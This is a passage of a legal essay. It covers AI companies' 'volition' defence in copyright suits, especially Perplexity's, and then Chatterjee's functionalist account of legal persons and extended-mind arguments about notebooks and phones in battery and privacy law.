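AI companies now use the volition requirement as a defence. Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web for pages relevant to a question and uses a language model to write a reply from them. The company has relied on volition against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). By August 2026 it was making a similar argument against CNN, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

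Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed against the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, contains the fullest version of this argument. Perplexity says that users start the process and everything afterwards is automatic. Several of the newspapers' examples come from prompts that asked for the contents of a particular article, and Perplexity suspects that the newspapers or their lawyers wrote those prompts.

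Scalia's test favours Perplexity on such prompts, because the user picked the article. Functional volition favours the newspapers if the engine can assess what it retrieves and decline to reproduce it, because the engine then resembles the Second Circuit's hypothetical employee more than the cable company's recorder. If the user asked a vaguer question and the engine chose which article to repeat, both tests would favour the newspapers.

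Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* noted in March 2026 that courts had not yet evaluated the defence for a generative AI search engine. Other rulings are only indirect evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that a federal court let authors proceed with a direct infringement claim over ChatGPT's outputs, but Perplexity points out that the volition argument was not before the judge. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports a similar result for news publishers suing Cohere. Cohere had challenged the direct claim only as it applied to summaries. In Germany, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for outputs that simple prompts produced, because OpenAI controls those outputs. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, the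 court accepted that users who provoke an output may take over that control.

This question has mattered more since March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. A company is now liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner must show that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. In New York, knowing about the infringement and materially contributing to it had been enough. Before *Cox*, Scalia could say that the volitional act requirement merely determines which kind of liability applies. Now a company that avoids direct liability for its outputs has a much better chance of avoiding liability for them altogether. Midjourney, an AI company, has also invoked the ruling, but the studios say it misreads the decision, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid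 To Trim Copyright Case*.

Volition may also matter for the training text that language models memorize. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which cites Chatterjee and Fromer, raises the possibility that a court will find no volitional act in memorization, since nobody decided to keep those passages. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) uses *Netcom* to argue against direct liability for them. Pager, by contrast, finds the volitional act in the developer's decision to assemble a library of copyrighted works and make it available for users to copy. Functional volition gives copyright owners little help with memorized passages, because ordinary training has no process for considering a passage and deciding not to retain it.

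### Where consciousness might still matter

Chatterjee and Fromer end with a hypothesis suggested to them by Erick Sam. Consciousness may matter where the law treats an actor as a rights holder, such as an author, or as an autonomous and responsible agent, as in criminal punishment. If the law only protects other people from the actor, as in copyright infringement, function may be enough. They leave defending this idea to future work. Wilful infringement for profit is also a crime, so under this hypothesis the same copying could require different kinds of volition in civil and criminal cases.

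Legal decisions have been consistent with the part of the hypothesis about authors, though not for the reason it gives. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal courts in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. By March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear the challenge, according to *Artificial intelligence and copyright*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The appeals court relied mainly on provisions of the Copyright Act that presuppose a human author, such as those on ownership, lifespan and heirs. Thaler would probably have lost even if his system had been conscious, as long as it could not own property.

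Machines' legal status is also an obstacle to treating them as agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent because an agent must be a person. Chatterjee and Fromer suggest reconsidering this rule, but they do not say what a human or a company would have to know or intend to count as a machine's principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar problem in an August 2026 computer hacking case. According to Masnick and Moody, in *Perplexity stories*, it ruled that when an AI tool gets into a computer, a person does the "accessing" under federal law, not the tool. That leaves the difficult question of which person did it.

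## Where does a legal person begin and end?

In their copyright essay, Chatterjee and Fromer asked whether a machine's states could satisfy the law by functioning in the right way, regardless of what they felt like. Chatterjee has since asked much the same about persons. *A Functionalist Theory of Legal Persons* (Chatterjee, 2024) argues that the law defines persons by how they function, not by what they are made of. Her January 2026 chapter applies this idea to objects such as notebooks. Chatterjee has released abstracts of both papers, which give her conclusions but only some of her reasons.

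### Persons by function

A legal person is whatever the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. Newborn babies, oil companies and the state of France all qualify, though they have little physically in common. Chatterjee thinks a single theory can cover them because the law takes, and should take, an "instrumentalist" view of the world. Just as a clock may contain springs or a quartz crystal, a legal person could consist of one human body or of ten thousand shareholders and employees, as long as the parts are organized the right way.

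The theory depends heavily on what a legal person must be able to do, which the abstract does not specify. If a legal person must be able to make contracts and answer for wrongs, newborns are not legal persons, because they can do neither. If those abilities are not required, many other things might be legal persons too.

In *Reconceptualizing the Theory of the Firm*, Petrin had already urged lawyers to stop arguing about whether a firm is a real entity, a fiction or an aggregate, and to look at its function. But Petrin meant the firm's economic function, while Chatterjee seems to use the word as philosophers of mind do, for the role something plays in a larger system.

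Chatterjee concludes that in law, an individual's boundaries, and the personal rights that go with them, should depart from the boundaries of the body much more openly than they do now. She also wants the law to consider collective persons other than corporations, as well as "contextual" persons, presumably meaning things that are persons for only some legal purposes.

Treating a group as one legal person can weaken its members' individual rights. Under the old common-law doctrine of coverture, as Kurki (2023) recalls in *Legal Personhood*, much of a wife's legal status merged into her husband's, and the law pretended that the couple were one person. A functionalist would need some way to stop a group's rights from absorbing those of its members.

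Chatterjee's last proposal is more tentative. She says purely functional mental states, including those of extended and artificial minds, "perhaps" ought to satisfy the law's mental state requirements. Her caution seems right, because the 2019 essay defended this view only for volition in copyright and suggested that criminal punishment might be different.

The proposal would not by itself make an AI system a legal person. In the copyright essay, the machine's volition made a company liable, rather than the machine. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, considers whether AI systems should have legal personality. He discusses instrumental reasons, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, and reasons based on a being's moral worth and autonomy. He finds neither kind sufficient yet.

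### Kurki's alternative

Most legal theorists have not looked for a nature that all legal persons share. On what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, a legal person is just anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. Calling something a legal person therefore tells us little about how the law treats it. Kurki defends a more demanding Bundle Theory, which defines legal personhood as a cluster of particular entitlements and burdens. Something can have some of these without the rest.

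Kurki also distinguishes active legal persons, who manage their own affairs and are responsible for what they do, from passive ones, such as infants, whose rights other people administer. This distinction accounts for newborns more easily than a single functional test would. In 2014, a New York court refused to give chimpanzees legal rights because they cannot bear duties. Kurki notes that if legal persons must have duties as well as rights, young children are not legal persons either.

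Kurki asks what it means to be a legal person and which things are, can be or should be one. Chatterjee also asks where one person stops and the rest of the world begins. That question would hardly make sense to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that a legal person simply is a set of rights and duties, distinct from the human being to whom the law attributes them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) draws a similar line between people and persons, and warns that even well-trained lawyers confuse them. But the right not to be struck protects something that, unlike a set of rights, has boundaries, and courts have had to decide where those boundaries are.

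### A plate and a notebook

Battery is the tort of intentionally making harmful or offensive contact with another person. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court considered whether the contact has to be with the body. Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician who worked for NASA, was in line for a buffet lunch at a professional meeting when a manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club would not serve him because of his race. The manager never touched Fisher, but the court found a battery because the plate was so closely connected with Fisher's body that grabbing it was an offence against him. It upheld the jury's award of $400 for his humiliation and $500 in punitive damages.

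This doctrine, known as extended personality, also covers things like clothing and canes. In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, a chapter for *Oxford Studies in Private Law Theory*, Chatterjee (2026) argues that it should cover objects that work with our minds much as clothes or glasses work with our bodies.

Her argument borrows a thought experiment from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 article "The Extended Mind". Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because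 the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her. They conclude that the notebook is part of his mind.

If someone burns the notebook, Otto can already sue for damage to his property, but a used notebook is worth almost nothing. Chatterjee would treat the burning as a violation of his body, similar to battery or false imprisonment. The comparison with false imprisonment perhaps fits better if the culprit hides the notebook, since Otto can then no longer find his way to the museum, even though nobody has locked him in.

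Chatterjee's proposal matters most when Otto is not holding the notebook. Snatching it from his hand is already a battery under *Fisher*, but taking it from the kitchen table while he sleeps is not, even though he loses just as much. However, nobody can tell by looking that a notebook on a table is serving as someone's memory, whereas the plate in *Fisher* was visibly in the man's hand. Battery is an intentional tort, and a cleaner who unknowingly throws the notebook away hardly intends to attack Otto. Courts could require the defendant to have known how Otto used it, which would mostly limit such claims to defendants who know him well.

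Suppose a visitor reads the notebook without permission and puts it back. Otto might have a claim for invasion of privacy, but Chatterjee thinks this understates the wrong, because the information in the notebook is effectively part of the contents of his mind. She would call the reading a "cognitive invasion", akin to coercion, compelled speech or self-incrimination. The visitor has learned what Otto remembers without Otto choosing to share it.

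The constitutional rights against compelled speech and self-incrimination restrain the government, so they offer only an analogy for what a visitor does. The comparison with coercion is also imperfect, because coercion usually works by pressuring someone's will, and Otto might have been asleep.

### From the notebook to the phone

Many people now use a phone as Otto uses his notebook, so Chatterjee's reasoning suggests that destroying someone's phone could be akin to battery. Carter and Palermos reached a similar conclusion about a decade earlier in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*. They argue that intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault. If a device can be such a part, then intentionally compromising it is plausibly assault too.

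They find support in a British precedent that counts any injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties" as bodily injury. But the precedent concerns parts of the body, so it helps only if a device can be part of the body.

Carter and Palermos imagine two people whose laptops are infected with the same malware. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to fit the way he thinks. Carter and Palermos hold that only the second owner has suffered an assault. By the same test, a phone that is merely property when new may become part of its owner over time.

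An obvious objection is that people can replace a phone and restore its contents from a backup. Carter and Palermos answer that if replaceability settled the matter, causing someone to lose a natural arm would become mere property damage once bionic arms worked just as well. But they concede that backups make damage to today's hardware less serious, and shift their concern to attacks on online accounts and the backups themselves. Erasing the only copy of someone's years of notes and messages would be the closest modern equivalent to burning Otto's notebook.

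Carter and Palermos's most striking example is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colour and wears a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. The British passport agency let him keep it on for his photograph. In 2012, police at a demonstration tried to pull it off because they believed he was filming them. Carter and Palermos say that treating damage to the device as mere property damage would be a prejudice in favour of biology. That seems right, but the example supports their argument less than it first appears to. American battery law would not need the extended mind to deal with it, since grabbing something attached to a man's head is a clearer case of battery than grabbing his lunch plate.

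Chatterjee's claim about reading would change the law on phones much more. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might think phones were "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos see some sympathy for the extended mind here. But *Riley* is a privacy ruling, and police with a warrant may read the phone, though they can't use a warrant to make suspects testify about what they remember. If a phone held the contents of its owner's mind, a warrant might no longer be enough.

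American law currently protects a phone's passcode more strongly than the data it unlocks. According to *The Privilege Against Cellphone Incrimination*, a memorized passcode is a classic example of the "contents of the mind" that a suspect may withhold. Some courts still let the government compel suspects to unlock a phone without revealing the code, while others forbid compelling even a fingerprint. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed officers to press a detained man's thumb to his phone because this "required no cognitive exertion", according to CAFE's *the thumb the thought and the fifth*. The legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks the dispute over unlocking matters little because the data inside can never be privileged.

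Chatterjee finds it odd to protect the six-digit passcode a suspect has memorized but not the years of memories it unlocks. A court that agreed with her would have to decide whether the police could still read a murderer's diary.

### How much of the world is in the mind?

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the internet may be part of everyone's, a worry that Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, calls "cognitive bloat". Clark and Chalmers tried to limit the thesis by noting that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted what it says when he wrote it down. Most web pages fail at least the last condition, but a phone's calendar may meet all of them.

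Carter and Palermos set a stricter condition, requiring person and device to affect each other continuously and so closely that nobody can separate the inputs of one from the outputs of the other. Working out a sum on paper qualifies, but a shopping list or a stored phone number does not. This limit is sensible, but Chatterjee can't easily adopt it and keep her central example, Otto, because his address for the museum looks a lot like a stored phone number.

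Even a limit on objects may not be enough. *Relational Equality for Extended Minds* argues that if the extended mind thesis is true, people have an interest in surroundings that support their thinking. The familiar layout of a care home might matter as much to a resident with dementia as a notebook does to Otto. But it would be strange to treat refurbishing the home as a battery against the resident.

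Other critics deny that the notes are beliefs, because beliefs adjust to one another. Someone who learns that a friend has moved will usually stop planning to visit the old house, but a notebook keeps the old address until its owner corrects it. In the book that Capriati reviews, Palermos replies that even if the notes are not beliefs, Otto's process of storing and retrieving information still extends into the notebook.

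This reply defends only part of Chatterjee's position. Burning the notebook disrupts the process, so it could still be like battery. But reading the notebook invades Otto's mind only if the pages hold mental contents.

The philosopher Brie Gertler objects that the thesis threatens the intuitions that people have privileged access to their own minds and that different people's minds are distinct. Otto has to read his notebook just as anyone else would, and if he shared it with his wife, their minds might overlap. Gertler accepts that if Otto's stored beliefs are part of his mind, the notebook is too, but she concludes that neither is part of it.

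This might not worry a lawyer, because the law already protects stored memories. A suspect can withhold a passcode even if they weren't thinking about it when the police asked. Chatterjee also says only that these objects "functionally" extend our bodies and that their information "effectively" constitutes the contents of our minds. She may need to show only that the law has the same reasons to protect the notebook as a memory, whichever theory of the mind is correct.

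### Are property and privacy enough?

The law could still protect Otto better without calling his notebook part of him. Courts could award damages for what it was worth to him, and legislatures could strengthen privacy law. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, examine a right against significant interference with one's mind, modelled on the right to bodily integrity. A legislature could write such a right to cover the objects people think with, without expanding the law of battery.

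Capriati thinks the law should distinguish thoughts from device data. Mind-reading seems much worse than reading someone's phone, perhaps because the data are already in words or pictures, while we hope that our thoughts can never be fully translated. Capriati also doubts that manipulating someone's mind through torture should have the same legal consequences as manipulating it through a device. This view is persuasive for most of what is on most phones, but less so for Otto or for the people Carter and Palermos describe, who use phones in place of memory they have lost to dementia or brain damage.

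Chatterjee might still want to extend battery because of cases like *Fisher*. The plate was worth very little, and Fisher probably could have found lunch elsewhere, but the court compensated him because the manager had wronged him and not just interfered with his plate. A property claim would not have addressed that wrong, and it may not address a similar one when someone burns Otto's notebook. But the law could recognize a wrong to Otto without treating every well-used phone as part of its owner, and a separate right looks like the better solution for ordinary phones.

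### Work in progress

Columbia Law School lists several unfinished papers on these themes: *Extending the Legal Person*, *Extended Selves and Extended Rights*, and *The Extended Self: A Framework for Information Rights*. They belong to a series on the "Extended Self" as a normative framework for legal persons. The list seems to predate the two recent papers, so some of these drafts may have become those papers. The last title suggests that Chatterjee also wants to apply the idea to rights over information, which would bring it closer to her work on copyright.

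Erick Sam is Chatterjee's co-author on two of the listed papers, *What's So Bad About Perfect Prediction?* and *Minds, Machines, and the Law: Toward a General Theory*. The second title suggests a sequel to the essay with Fromer. Chatterjee is also preparing a proposal for a book called *The Identity Prism*.
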